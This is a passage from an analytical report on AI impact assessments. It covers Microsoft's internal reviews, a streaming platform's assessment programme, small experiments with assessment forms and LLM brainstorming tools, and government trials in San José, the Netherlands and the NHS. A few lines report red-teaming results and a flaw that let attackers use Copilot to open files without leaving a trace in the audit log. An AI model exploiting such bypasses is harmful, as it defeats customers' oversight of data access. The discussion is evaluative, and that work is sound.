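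These reports rarely give figures from before and after a change. Phi-4, a small model that accepts speech as well as text, is an exception. In tests, it inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from the speaker's voice in 27% of cases. After the team added an instruction not to do this, the rate fell to 0.4%. Red teaming uncovered the problem, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of testing than for the value of filling in a form. Developers can also download Phi-4 and run it without the instruction.

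Microsoft's human resources department uses a writing assistant much as Canada's pay offices do. Copilot summarises employees' cases and drafts answers to their questions about benefits and company policy, and an adviser reviews each answer. Microsoft reports that the department handles 20% more cases and that 72% of advisers use the tool each month. It does not report how many answers were wrong or how many errors the advisers caught, although an assessment should have made those the first things to measure.

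### What an outsider can check

A customer can confirm that Cowork asks for permission or that the web search switch works. Anyone can read the 2022 template and the product documentation, including 20 "application and platform cards" that Microsoft published between January and September 2026. But only Microsoft can confirm how many reviews took place, how a product was originally designed, what reviewers demanded and whether managers ever overruled them. The causes listed in the table also come from Microsoft's own account.

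Outside certification gives only limited assurance about a product's risks. In early 2025, an independent body certified Microsoft 365 Copilot under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that calls for an impact assessment process. SURF had found four high risks in the product and was still advising its members not to use it. The two judgements are compatible because the certificate covers how a company manages risk, whereas SURF assessed the risks that remained in one product.

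Outsiders also find faults that internal reviews miss. Researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log, which customers use to see who has accessed what. Microsoft fixed the fault, searched more than 90 million security logs, and says it found no evidence that customers had been harmed. Customers who relied on that log in their own assessments would have been relying on a safeguard that attackers could bypass.

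### Assessments at an audio-streaming company

Microsoft's reports contain little about what it is like for a product team to do an assessment, or about findings that led nowhere. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) covers both in more detail. The researchers worked with teams on 107 assessments at a large, unnamed music and podcast platform and drew on interviews with eight employees.

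In 2021 the company wrote a central set of requirements for every team that builds algorithmic systems. It trained the teams and assigned each one a representative with additional training. The teams then completed a form of more than two dozen questions about their system's data, its effects on listeners and creators, and who was responsible for it. The form also covered the realistic worst case if the system made errors and the outside advice the team most wanted.

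The representative helped the team complete the form, reviewed it, and turned the problems it identified into a plan of work. This arrangement made follow-up more likely because someone was responsible for the next step. It also weakened the review, because a reviewer who has helped write the answers is poorly placed to challenge them. The company intended the form to show where more technical testing was needed, not to replace it.

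The teams identified many ways people could lose out. One system created compilations of an artist's work only if the artist had released a minimum number of tracks. Systems that favoured popular creators made it harder for new ones to find an audience and earn money. Fraud detection could cancel a genuine customer's subscription. Listeners in newer markets could get worse recommendations because the company had less data about them, and people searching in languages other than English could get worse results.

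The minimum number of tracks is a deliberate rule, so it does harm when the system works as designed. Data & Society worried that assessments would overlook such harms, but some teams noticed them when prompted by a form to think about who might be excluded.

Ashar and colleagues report that the assessments helped start projects that improved recommendations and search. Teams limited their data use to what the product needed, going beyond what privacy law required. They also added safety mechanisms against unintentionally promoting content, and the assessments informed work on dangerous and deceptive material.

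These are real design changes, if the account is right, but the paper gives no count of the systems that changed, so the benefits could come from 50 assessments or from five. The form's question about changes covered both what a team had already done and what it could do in future, so some of the remedies teams listed predate the assessment and others may never have happened. Ashar and colleagues did not compare these teams with teams that had not done an assessment. They were also studying a process they had taken part in, which could have made them generous. They admit that the assessments "do not always deliver organizational momentum and solutions", and they describe the obstacles in more detail than the benefits.

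### Why findings stalled

Many teams could describe a possible harm but did not know how much of it was too much. The form included a question about the threshold at which a team would correct an unequal effect on listeners or creators, but teams wanted the company to tell them which thresholds were acceptable. Without an agreed threshold, a team might learn that recommendations were worse in one country and still have no clear reason to delay a launch. Some teams also lacked a baseline for comparison or the data to run the test.

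Old systems caused a different problem. After reorganisations, teams had inherited software that others had written, sometimes long before, and that nobody on the new team fully understood. Changing it was risky because other parts of the product depended on it. Responsibility was also unclear when one team's system used the output of another's. The team using the output might see the harm, but it had little influence over the priorities of the team producing it.

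Ashar and colleagues found that even when teams knew what to do, they struggled to make time for problems they had identified themselves because their engineers had other things to build. This was especially true before the company made the work an official priority. Telling staff that assessments were "the right thing to do" did not always motivate them. Practical guidance and recognition from managers worked better, and Ashar and colleagues recommend including the work in goals and performance reviews.

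Teams found the academic categories of harm too vague to act on, and in several interviews employees said that the gap between general principles and practical needs made people less committed. Better instructions would help, and companies can test them before they become compulsory. In 2020 Open Loop, a policy programme backed by Facebook, had ten European AI companies apply a draft assessment law and a handbook to their own products. The trial mainly tested whether companies could understand and follow the draft. It could not show whether a company that understood the draft would pay for repairs.

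### Which lessons apply to writing assistants

The streaming company's systems choose from a catalogue of existing recordings. They cannot generate a false delivery date or reverse the meaning of a sentence, so the study provides no evidence on whether an assessment helps prevent such errors. Some of the remedies also don't transfer to language models. Editors can add neglected artists to a pool of recommended music, but nobody can check in advance every sentence a model might write.

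The need for thresholds does apply to text, and may be greater there. The streaming company can count how often it recommends new artists, whereas people may disagree about whether a rewrite has changed the tone of an email. This is a good reason to set thresholds before testing, as the team in the invented example did. Speed matters in both cases too. One streaming system had to assemble its content within a tenth of a second, which limited the analysis it could run. Inline suggestions have to appear quickly, which leaves little time to check each one for invented facts.

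Divided responsibility is probably a worse problem for a writing assistant. Teams at the streaming company had trouble influencing their own colleagues, but a company that builds its assistant on another firm's language model has to influence a supplier with thousands of other customers.

### Who reads the result

The main argument for internal assessment is that insiders can act early and know where to look. SURF's assessors had to infer what Copilot was doing from network traffic and Microsoft's answers, while Microsoft's teams could read the code. Engineers also know about informal fixes and old faults that aren't in any public document. No outside body has the staff to examine 2,500 products and features a year, and most features would launch before an external assessment of them was finished.

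Keeping assessments private may also encourage honesty. An engineer can more easily write "we have no idea whether this works in Hindi" if a journalist won't read it, though the fear of lawsuits remains.

Nobody outside Microsoft can compel it to act on what it finds in its assessments. Its central reviewers can impose requirements on a product team, but the reviewers and the team work for the same executives, who also want the product to sell. If those executives accept a risk to users in order to meet a launch date, the users will probably never learn that a reviewer objected. Microsoft therefore has internal accountability but no accountability forum in Metcalf and colleagues' sense.

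A company could keep most of the advantages of internal assessment and still let outsiders check some of its work. It could publish how many reviews led to a change, a delay or a cancellation without revealing trade secrets. It could also let large customers or an independent auditor read a random sample of completed assessments, including the original plans and the reviewers' objections. Product teams might resist this less than their managers would, since several teams at the streaming company told Ashar and colleagues that they wanted to work with outside experts.

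## Experiments on what completing an assessment changes

Ashar and colleagues could not compare the streaming company's teams with teams that did no assessments, a comparison that controlled studies can provide. Since 2023, researchers have run several small studies in which people filled in assessment forms, read finished reports or brainstormed possible harms. None followed a product to launch. Most of the products were imaginary, so the studies measured what people thought and proposed to do.

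### Three forms in one classroom

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 students complete an impact assessment during one 80-minute Zoom class in March 2023. The students were taking an elective on the ethics of AI and already knew some machine learning. They worked in teams of three or four, and each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the product's users.

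Each team used one of three forms: Canada's scored questionnaire, Microsoft's template, or a voluntary online form from the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of US federal technology officials. The Canadian form was version 0.10.0, the one Canada's pay department used for its assistant. Half of the students assessed a lifelike video chatbot that could play any character the user chose, and the other half assessed the same technology as a product for first-round job interviews. Every student answered the same questions alone before and after the exercise.

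Half of the students changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness, safety or privacy, was most urgent for their product. On a scale from 1 to 5, average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Students also held machine learning experts more responsible for dealing with the problems (4.24 before, 4.50 afterwards).

Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, which estimate how easily chance could produce a result, because the class was so small. A rough calculation suggests that the rise in concern was more than chance. Nineteen students changed their rating, and 15 of them became more concerned. If each had been equally likely to become more or less concerned, 15 or more would have become more concerned only about 1% of the time. Of the nine students whose excitement changed, seven became less excited, and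 chance would produce seven or more about 9% of the time. Both percentages are probably too low, because students on the same team had just discussed the product and may have influenced each other.

The experiment also had no comparison group that discussed the product for the same length of time without a form. Talking about a lifelike chatbot with classmates might by itself make people more concerned. Some students may have chosen a different value as most urgent the second time simply because they found several of the seven equally pressing.

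The differences between the forms are more informative, because all the teams had a discussion. Microsoft's template has a question about stereotyping, and five students who had used it named stereotyping as a top concern afterwards. No one who had used another form did. Several who had used the US form, the only one with a question about people under 18, worried about the general chatbot's effect on children. Some who had used the Canadian form, which has detailed sections on mitigation, afterwards wanted audit trails.

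A form therefore seems to work partly as a list of reminders, so a team whose form has no question about invented facts, as in the pay offices, isn't prompted to consider them. But people can also think of harms without a form. Before seeing one, a student worried that the chatbot might mislead users with false or radical ideas, and another expected applicants to trick the interviewer with the right keywords. The students answered while the form was still fresh in their minds, so the study can't show whether they would remember stereotyping a month later, when choosing training data.

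After the exercise, more students went beyond naming a problem and suggested something the company could do, such as providing a way to check whether a recording was real. This is a small step towards planning, though none of the students would have to build what they suggested.

### Products with no fixed use

Johnson and Heidari expected the forms to suit the general chatbot less well than the interviewer, and the students' comments on all three forms supported this. The complaint was most common with the Canadian form, where five of the 12 users raised it. One said the form seemed meant for someone who both builds a model and applies it to a particular task. Microsoft's template caused a similar problem because a team had to choose one description of the role of humans, even if several could apply depending on what users did.

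Concern nevertheless rose more among students who assessed the general chatbot (by 0.47 points) than among those who assessed the interviewer (by 0.16). The responsibility that the chatbot group placed on experts rose less (by 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the interviewer group). Perhaps students found a product with unlimited uses more worrying but could not see whose job it was to fix it. This is a guess, because there were only about two teams for each combination of form and product.

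Students who assessed the interviewer were more likely to choose fairness as the most urgent value, while those who assessed the general chatbot more often chose safety or human autonomy. A team can test fairness in hiring, for example by comparing results for different groups of applicants. Testing a chatbot's safety is harder when it could be a tutor, a friend or a fake relative. This supports choosing specific uses before filling in the form, as the team assessing the invented writing assistant did.

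Many students also said they knew too little about the product to answer. This was partly because the exercise gave them only a one-paragraph description, but real teams that assess a product at the idea stage also have to guess about its data and model.

One student, confused by the Canadian scores, wanted to review a finished draft to see which answers would lower the result. This could help teams find useful safeguards, but it would also show careless ones which answers to change.

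### Templates designed with their users

Better forms might solve some of these problems. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2024) describes a form for researchers at technology companies, designed with 25 such researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or similar work. The seventh and final version has 16 questions, examples of possible harms, and a section for ranking the risks and planning how to address them. Users can answer the questions on harms in any order, because many researchers moved back and forth between considering who might be affected and how.

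Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company then had a week to try the form on their own projects, a more realistic test than the classroom exercise. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and 11 went back to it at least once. On a five-point scale, they gave it 4.07 for helping them identify negative effects and 3.67 for helping them prepare measures to mitigate them. Twelve agreed that it had convinced them, or convinced them further, to consider the harm their research might do.

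One intern had assumed that a tool for blind people could have no negative effects. While completing the form, the intern found some, and later told the researchers that the system's design would change to reduce them. This is the closest any of the studies came to a design change, but the study ended before anyone could see whether the intern followed through.

All 15 interns would recommend the form to others, but eight did not agree that they would use it again. Many found it too long. One would complete it if the team planned to discuss it at a meeting, but might not do so voluntarily. An expert who advised on the design said that assessments at their own organisation improved drastically once researchers learned that their manager and some senior executives would read them. This is one person's impression, but it fits Metcalf and colleagues' argument that the effect of an assessment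 depends on who receives it.

In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tested how useful a finished report is to its readers. Eight people who develop AI and five compliance experts read two reports on the same AI meeting companion app, developed at a large technology company. One report followed a new template based on the EU AI Act, a US government risk framework and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. The other had much the same content but followed the structure that Stahl and colleagues had found to be typical of earlier assessments.

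The readers spent up to 15 minutes on each report and rated it on 12 statements. They found the new report more complete and broader in scope, and both reports easy to use. One reader said the risk section, which cites the AI Act, was enough to convince them that the companion was high-risk. But none of the readers had written the report or had to make a decision using it, so the study did not test how completing an assessment affects a team.

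It is also a little uncertain who the readers were. Bogucka and colleagues describe them as new participants, but the ages, fields and years of experience listed for the eight developers almost exactly match those of eight people who had helped design the template. This may be an error in the table, but if the two groups were the same people, the developers were evaluating their own work.

### Language models that help assessors

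Six of the readers in that study wanted software that would help fill in the report. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at such a tool with *AHA!* ("Anticipating Harms of AI"), which they built around GPT-3. The program makes a grid with the people a system affects down the side and the errors the system could make along the top. For each cell, it writes the start of a sentence, such as one about a wrongly rejected applicant who "may be harmed because". GPT-3 and 98 paid crowd workers then completed the sentences.

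This produced 4,113 examples for five imaginary systems, and the researchers judged only 7% of them to be nonsense or not harmful. GPT-3 and the paid workers together covered more kinds of harm than either did alone. For the hiring system, they found an average of 13.6 kinds per affected group, compared with about 11 for each alone. However, the combined set had about twice as many examples, so doubling either source might also have increased the variety. When a prompt mentioned financial strain, more of the completions concerned money or jobs, much as the students' concerns had reflected the forms they used.

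Nine professionals and academics with experience in responsible AI then reviewed the results. Each found plausible harms that they thought they would otherwise have missed, such as stress on content moderators. However, all five systems made yes-or-no judgements. A grid of wrongful acceptances and rejections would need different columns for a writing assistant, whose errors include changing the tone of a text or giving a false date.

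In a stronger test, Lee, Yang and colleagues (*PRIVY*, 2026) randomly assigned 24 people who work on AI products, none of them privacy experts, to one of two versions of a privacy assessment. Twelve used a program in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested uses and risks. The other 12 followed the same steps in an ordinary Google document. Each person assessed either a meeting summariser or a feature that selects the audience for a social media post. They had 25 minutes to describe the three privacy risks they thought most important and 15 minutes to plan how to reduce them.

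Thirteen privacy experts rated the reports on a six-point scale without knowing which version each person had used. On this scale, 3 means "slightly disagree" and 4 means "slightly agree":

| Statement the experts rated | With the language model | Document only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
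| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The language model may not explain all of them, since one group used an interactive program and the other a static document. Better prose may also have contributed to the differences, because experts might take a clearly described risk more seriously. Both groups completed an assessment, so the trial shows only the effect of assistance, not of assessing a product.

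The participants found the two versions about equally useful and easy to use, though the experts rated the results about a full point apart. Assessors' opinions of a tool are therefore a poor guide to the quality of the assessments they produce with it. This weakens the evidence from the interns, which consists mostly of their own ratings.

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) studied teams instead of individuals in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. They held ten workshops in England with 54 people. Six teams discussed a chatbot that offers companionship and emotional support, and four discussed a system for allocating kidney transplants. Half of the teams had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which gave hints, sorted the team's notes and found real incidents on request. An earlier version had added ideas without being asked, and participants in the design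 workshops found it intrusive and patronising.

For the companion chatbot, the teams with AI listed 242 benefits, risks and mitigation measures, and the teams without it listed 163. Outside raters also scored the AI-assisted teams' ideas higher on most criteria. For example, their mitigation measures averaged 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility, compared with 3.31 for the other teams. For the kidney system, the teams with AI again listed more (138 compared with 98), but the quality was mostly similar. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, and probably few of them knew much about transplants, so their views on the kidney system deserve less weight. Each product also had only two or three teams with AI and the same number without, so one unusually active team could have greatly affected the results.

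The effect on people's feelings was the opposite of what Johnson and Heidari found. After assessing the chatbot, participants who had used AI were less anxious about it than those who had not, and more comfortable recommending it to a friend. One explained that the process had highlighted how hard engineers and developers were trying to reduce the risks. But the chatbot was imaginary, and the team had only written down ideas for reducing its risks. A long list of mitigation measures may reassure people before anyone has carried out any of them.

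### Whether finding more harms leads to better decisions

Finding more harms should help up to a point, because a team can't deliberately fix a problem it hasn't noticed. But suppose the team behind a writing assistant has time to fix only three faults. Extending its list of possible harms from ten to forty will improve the product only if a new entry is worse than one of the three it would have fixed anyway, and the team recognises this. In the trial by Lee and colleagues, each participant had to choose three risks, which makes the trial closer to a real decision than a count of ideas is.

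A long list of harms can even hinder a team. One professional interviewed by Buçinca and colleagues feared that the real work would become sorting through the harms to find the ones a team could act on. Another wanted help deciding which harms were serious enough to deal with. But a third thought a "long laundry list" would help convince colleagues that a system was dangerous. The length of a list could therefore affect a decision even if nobody worked through the entries.

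Describing a harm precisely is probably more useful than listing more harms. Govers and colleagues told their teams that "mental health" was too vague a risk for developers to act on, whereas "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough to suggest a remedy. Similarly, an engineer working on a writing assistant can test for "the grammar function sometimes reverses a negative", but "may produce errors" is too vague to test. A precise description also makes it easier to set a threshold, which many teams at the streaming company lacked.

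Even a well-described harm will be addressed only if someone with the authority to act does so. One of Lee and colleagues' participants said they could raise a privacy risk, but the company's leaders would decide whether to redesign the feature or release it anyway. Another expected their boss to say that privacy was not the first priority. None of these studies included a boss who could object, so participants could propose expensive remedies without defending the cost.

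### When assessors accept generated text

Language models can also make it easier to complete an assessment without thinking. Teams in the workshops mostly turned to the AI when they ran out of ideas or time, and one participant said that under time pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said". Real teams often complete assessments shortly before a launch, when the pressure is probably greater. A participant in Lee and colleagues' study expected inexperienced staff to glance at a suggestion and accept it.

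The tools' designers tried to prevent this. In the privacy program, users had to rate how relevant and severe a suggested risk was before they could add it to the report. For mitigation, the model only asked questions and left the answers to the user. In the workshops by Govers and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, and several participants wanted to develop their own ideas first. These results are encouraging, but the participants knew researchers were watching, and an employee alone with an overdue form may behave differently.

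If a model could write a careful-looking report in seconds, the report would no longer be good evidence of careful thought. The record that Selbst values would also become less reliable, because a generated explanation could describe considerations the team never discussed, and a regulator reading it years later might not be able to tell. Companies could reduce the problem by keeping a dated copy of the team's first unaided draft with the final version.

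Models may also miss some kinds of risk. Govers and colleagues observed that the AI mostly suggested risks about what the model could or could not do, while people suggested more long-term effects on society. If a team uses the same model in its writing assistant and in its assessment tool, the tool may miss some of the assistant's faults.

Researchers could test whether teams accept suggestions carelessly by adding a few irrelevant or false ones and counting how many end up in the report. A week later, they could also ask team members to name, without looking at the document, the product's three worst risks and what the team had decided to do about them.

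### Changes in thinking and changes in plans

The table groups the results by type of change. It has no column for shipped products because none of the studies measured them.

| Study | Comparison | Thinking | Plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johnson and Heidari | Before and after; three forms | More concern, different priorities | More students suggested remedies |
| Deng and colleagues | None | 12 of 15 interns more convinced that they should consider harm | One intended to change a system |
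| Bogucka and colleagues | Two reports | Readers found one more complete | Not measured |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Paid workers, GPT-3 or both | Nine experts saw harms they would have missed | Not measured |
| Lee and colleagues | With or without a language model | 10 of 24 saw more risks or fewer benefits | Experts rated AI-assisted plans higher |
| Govers and colleagues | With or without a language model | Less anxiety about the chatbot with AI | More mitigation measures with AI |

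The last two studies provide the best evidence on plans. They show that assistance can improve a plan, but because every group in both studies carried out some kind of assessment, they do not show whether a team with an assessment plans better than one that spends the same time on ordinary design work.

### A trial that could measure design changes

A convincing test would randomly assign real products to be assessed or not, and then examine what the company launched. It would need many products. Suppose 30% of teams make a significant safety improvement before launch without an assessment, and 50% do so with one. If *p* and *q* are these two proportions, the number of products needed in each group is roughly

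7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The 7.84 comes from the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The formula gives about 90 products per group. If assessments raised the proportion only to 40%, the trial would need about 350 per group. A trial with 12 per group, like the privacy trial, would miss even the larger effect more than four times out of five. Microsoft reviews enough products to run a large enough trial, but most universities and government departments do not.

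Before the random draw, each team would give someone outside the company a dated plan listing the product's features, defaults, data and known faults. Teams without an assessment would get the same number of extra hours for ordinary planning, so that the trial did not merely measure the benefit of more time. Products that share code or staff would have to be in the same group, because otherwise a team could copy a safeguard from a team that had done an assessment. The trial would need more products as a result.

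At launch, outside reviewers would compare each product with its original plan without knowing which group it belonged to. They would need to examine the product itself, because teams that complete assessments write down more of what they do and could appear to have changed more. The count would have to include cancelled products, since dropping a harmful idea may be the most valuable result.

The reviewers would also run the same tests on every product of the same type. For writing assistants, they could count the facts each product alters in the same 20,000 texts. If they only counted the changes teams made, they would record a new warning label as a success even if it made no difference. Repeating the tests six months later would show whether the improvements had lasted through new models and updates.

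Withholding assessments could expose people to harm, and a company can't withhold one that the law requires. A company could limit the trial to low-risk features, or it could assess every product and randomly choose whether to do so before the team settles the design or shortly before launch. Randomizing the timing would directly test the claim that early assessment changes more. The company could also randomly assign each result to either the team's own manager or an independent reviewer who can delay the launch. If Metcalf and colleagues are right about accountability, the same form should lead to more changes when the reader has that power.

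Researchers could first run a cheaper experiment, giving 180 small teams a working writing assistant and two days to choose its instructions, defaults and access to files. Half of the teams would spend two of those hours on an assessment. All of them would earn a bonus for speed and user satisfaction, so that making the assistant safer could reduce their bonus. The researchers would then test each finished assistant for leaks, altered facts and worse service for second-language writers. The setting would still be artificial, but the experiment would measure a product that someone had built.

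## Public-sector trials in San José, the Netherlands and the NHS

Governments have also tried impact assessments on systems that officials were testing, buying or already using. These trials had no comparison groups, but unlike the experiments, they involved real budgets and real critics. San José, California, changed a project while an assessment was under way. The Dutch government's trial of 15 assessments recorded no change to any system. In Britain, a plan for the National Health Service (NHS) would have required companies to complete an assessment to get access to health data.

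### Cameras that looked for tents

In July 2023 San José's city council told its staff to find out whether object detection software, which recognises things in camera images, could automate enforcement of the city's 72-hour parking limit. According to Young and Kneese's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2025), the city then put cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove through one district, and companies used the footage to train their software. The software learned to recognise potholes, dumped rubbish and blocked bike lanes, but also tents and vehicles that people might be living in.

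San José's digital privacy office expected objections. It was already working with Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab on an assessment that would let local organisations respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Most of the residents who raised concerns with the lab worked on immigrants' rights. The city contacted groups that represent homeless people.

An accuracy test would not have revealed residents' concerns. Many feared that the city would use the software to penalise people rather than help them find housing. They wanted to know whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or connecting people to services. They also questioned whether the city was doing enough about high rents, which were pushing people into vehicles.

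The assessment was still under way in March 2024 when the Guardian ran a front-page article about the pilot. Its reporter, Todd Feathers, wrote that no other American city was known to be running such a pilot. Planetizen's *San Jose Is Training AI to Identify Homeless Camps* (2024) quotes Feathers's warning that other cities might copy San José because it is a leader in how governments buy technology. The public reaction was fierce, and city staff said they would reassess the project. The city then dropped encampments, lived-in vehicles and "vehicle blight" from its goals and concentrated on road safety, which had emerged as a priority for residents during the assessment.

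### How much the press and the assessment each contributed

The press was probably the main reason the city acted when it did. The Guardian raised many of the same concerns as the residents, but Young and Kneese say its article did more to make the city respond. Their account is more believable because they had every reason to credit their own organisation's assessment instead. Nover, in *Can AI fix your city?*, also reports that opposition led officials to scrap plans to collect data on vehicles used as shelters, and does not mention an assessment.

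The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* includes rules for the footage that date from December 2023. The timing also fits, because the city updated these rules in April 2024, within weeks of the article. The list of authorised uses includes potholes, large dumped items, graffiti, parking violations and abandoned vehicles, but not tents or lived-in vehicles. However, the city does not show what it changed in April, so the list may have been the same in December.

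The assessment may have had more influence on what the city did instead, because it gave officials an alternative that they knew residents wanted. But the project already included potholes and blocked bike lanes before the article appeared, so the city may just have kept the uncontroversial part.

Technical problems could also explain some of the change. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the city's status report on the first phase, which ran until July 2024 and tested software from four vendors. The city removed graffiti and encampment detection because of limited capacity and privacy concerns. The software found potholes with 97% accuracy but lived-in vehicles with only 12.5%, so the city lost very little by giving up that feature. It is unclear whether officials knew about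 the low accuracy when the Guardian article came out.

Later, the city also had a financial reason to keep focusing on road safety. The Toyota Mobility Foundation gave the project $260,000, and the Business Wire announcement emphasised safer streets for pedestrians and cyclists.

The city might still have dropped the tents without the article, since it had always intended to use residents' comments before adopting the technology more widely. But it would probably have done so later, and with less pressure to drop the idea completely. The assessment contributed to the new direction but doesn't account for the whole design change.

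The extent of the change is also a little uncertain. The City of San José's September 2025 news release, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, still lists lived-in vehicles among the things the AI was trained to spot, though this may describe the original pilot. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects* describes the second phase as a search for hazards such as potholes, illegal dumping and debris.

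Parking enforcement could still harm people who live in their vehicles, even without a "lived-in" label. A camera can report that a van has been in one place for more than 72 hours without recognising that somebody lives in it. In the first phase, this kind of detection was unreliable because the software lost track of vehicles that had moved slightly. If detection improves, people living in their vehicles could face the penalties that residents feared.

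### What the assessors recommended

Young and Kneese make four recommendations for future assessments:

- Report findings directly to senior decision-makers, who have a strong reason to avoid a public scandal.
- Treat a slower timetable as valuable in itself, because staff who spend time listening to residents become more sensitive to their concerns.
- Hold assessment sessions in public and publish early findings, but keep some sessions private for the people most at risk.
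- Work with journalists, campaigners and others who can bring the findings to the attention of people in power.

The case for publishing assessments is strong. City staff told Young and Kneese that the assessment could have addressed some of the concerns in the Guardian article if it had been public or posted earlier. Working with journalists is riskier, as Young and Kneese acknowledge, because assessors usually need the organisation's cooperation to examine its system. A city may not invite assessors back if it expects them to brief reporters.

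The argument for delay is less convincing, because extra time helps only if somebody uses it to reconsider the design. Residents strongly supported using AI to find potholes, and a slower project leaves the potholes unrepaired for longer.

Journalists would find it harder to play the same role for a writing assistant. A city training cameras to find homeless people is a much easier front-page story than a product that makes millions of opinions sound slightly more extreme, even if the product affects more people. The press is more likely to help with a leak of private emails or a letter that falsely accuses somebody of a crime.

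The city also had more bargaining power than most users of a writing assistant. If one of its four vendors had insisted on detecting tents, the city could have refused to buy the software. A council choosing a writing assistant for its staff has similar power, but a person using one for private email can only cancel the subscription, which would hardly affect the developer.

### Fifteen assessments in the Dutch government

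The Dutch trial used the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), the form that SLM started for Microsoft 365 Copilot and then abandoned. Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry in 2021, before the EU adopted its own FRIA duty. In *FRAIA in action*, Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) report on 15 assessments that the university and a government IT team guided in 2023.

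Fourteen organisations took part. The municipality of The Hague assessed two algorithms, and the other 13 organisations assessed one each:

- the municipalities of Almere, Assen, Den Bosch, Enschede, Haarlem and Veenendaal
- the provinces of North Brabant and South Holland
- the Tax and Customs Administration
- the Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, a military police force
- Logius, a government IT agency
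- the Education Inspectorate
- the Open State Foundation.

The algorithms ranged from fixed business rules to machine learning, in fields such as social services, public order and environmental protection. The Open State Foundation's case concerned generative AI in the public sector but was unfinished when Straatman and colleagues wrote their report.

Each assessment was supposed to take five hours of discussion, usually spread over three days, plus half an hour of preparation and half an hour of evaluation. Between three and 20 people attended a session, and Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight. With eight people, the discussions alone take 40 hours of staff time. Two or three outside supervisors helped with each assessment.

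Five hours was enough for many organisations, but not for a very deep examination. The government IT team found that there was often only time to discuss data quality or an algorithm's performance in the abstract. The team had warned organisations in its intake form that they would not complete a full assessment during the pilot.

### No recorded changes

Straatman and colleagues record no case in which an organisation altered, delayed or dropped a system because of the assessment. They do report that some discussions uncovered ethical problems so serious that the participants had to review the case with the people responsible. One participant also said the assessment had revealed things that the organisation needed to act on. Straatman and colleagues do not say what happened next in either case.

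This is only weak evidence that the assessments had no effect. The trial was meant to encourage organisations to use the form and to collect their opinions of it. Straatman and colleagues made the feedback anonymous, and in principle Utrecht University had no access to the completed forms. The evaluation questionnaire had a question about what participants would do with the results, but none about what they had changed. An organisation could have withdrawn an algorithm a month later without the withdrawal appearing in the report.

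Timing may matter more, because almost all the organisations chose an algorithm they had already developed or put into use, so they were mostly checking whether they had dealt with its risks. Researchers have complained that officials carry out older kinds of impact assessment too late, and the same complaint applies here.

The participants were also volunteers, and Straatman and colleagues point out that this made very risky or controversial algorithms less likely to come up. The organisers first invited only municipalities, but received too few applications and had to open the trial to other bodies.

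### What participants found hard

Some organisations struggled even to choose a case because they were unsure whether a piece of software counted as an algorithm or affected anyone's fundamental rights. They wanted a short preliminary check to determine when a full assessment was necessary.

Others had trouble with the questions, some of which were open to several interpretations. The form had no guidance on when an answer was good enough. Participants also complained that many questions overlapped with those in a DPIA. The form had no action list, so a team could agree that something was wrong without assigning anyone to fix it. Microsoft's template has a similar gap.

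Getting the right people together was difficult as well. Some participants did not know why they had been invited, and discussions slowed when participants lacked basic knowledge of the case. But when only the essential staff attended, nobody was there to ask critical questions. Software suppliers found the sessions instructive, and their explanations helped officials understand the algorithms. Several suppliers said the work took a lot of time and that they would have to charge the client for it.

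Participants were still mostly positive. Those who had been sceptical told the organisers they were pleasantly surprised, often because they had heard colleagues from other professions explain their choices. This is evidence of a change in thinking, though it comes from volunteers.

The public played very little part. Straatman and colleagues list about 50 roles among participants in the sessions, mostly officials, lawyers, technical staff and suppliers, and one of them is "citizen". The list leaves out duplicates, so more than one citizen may have attended. Some organisations openly questioned what a citizens' panel would add.

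Councils could use the Dutch method for a writing assistant if they shared the work, as Dutch universities did with Copilot through SURF. Straatman and colleagues suggest that municipalities with the same algorithm might reuse all or part of each other's assessments. A small supplier will probably send an engineer to a five-hour discussion with an important customer, but a developer with millions of users is more likely to send one if two hundred towns ask together than if one town asks alone.

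Before signing a contract, the councils would also have to decide who could refuse the product. Some organisations in the trial had not thought about why they were doing the assessment, who would receive it or whether it would inform a decision.

### Health data as a bargaining tool

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, worked with the NHS AI Lab, a health service unit, on an AIA for companies that want to use health data. Their design gives the assessment more force by tying it to data access. The institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) reports that the lab had committed to a trial in which private firms seeking data held by a public body would have to complete the assessment.

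This could work well because a company often needs health data before it can build its product. A company that wants to train a program to read scans, for example, can still change the program's purpose or include more kinds of patients, and it may have few other sources of suitable scans. By contrast, San José was already testing its cameras when residents gave their views, and most of the Dutch organisations had finished their algorithms.

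But the duty would be only procedural. A company could admit that its program might work less well for Black patients, propose a vague remedy, and still expect to receive the data. The institute considered using an independent assessor, at least in the short term. The assessor would have real influence only if the health service were willing to refuse access after a poor assessment.

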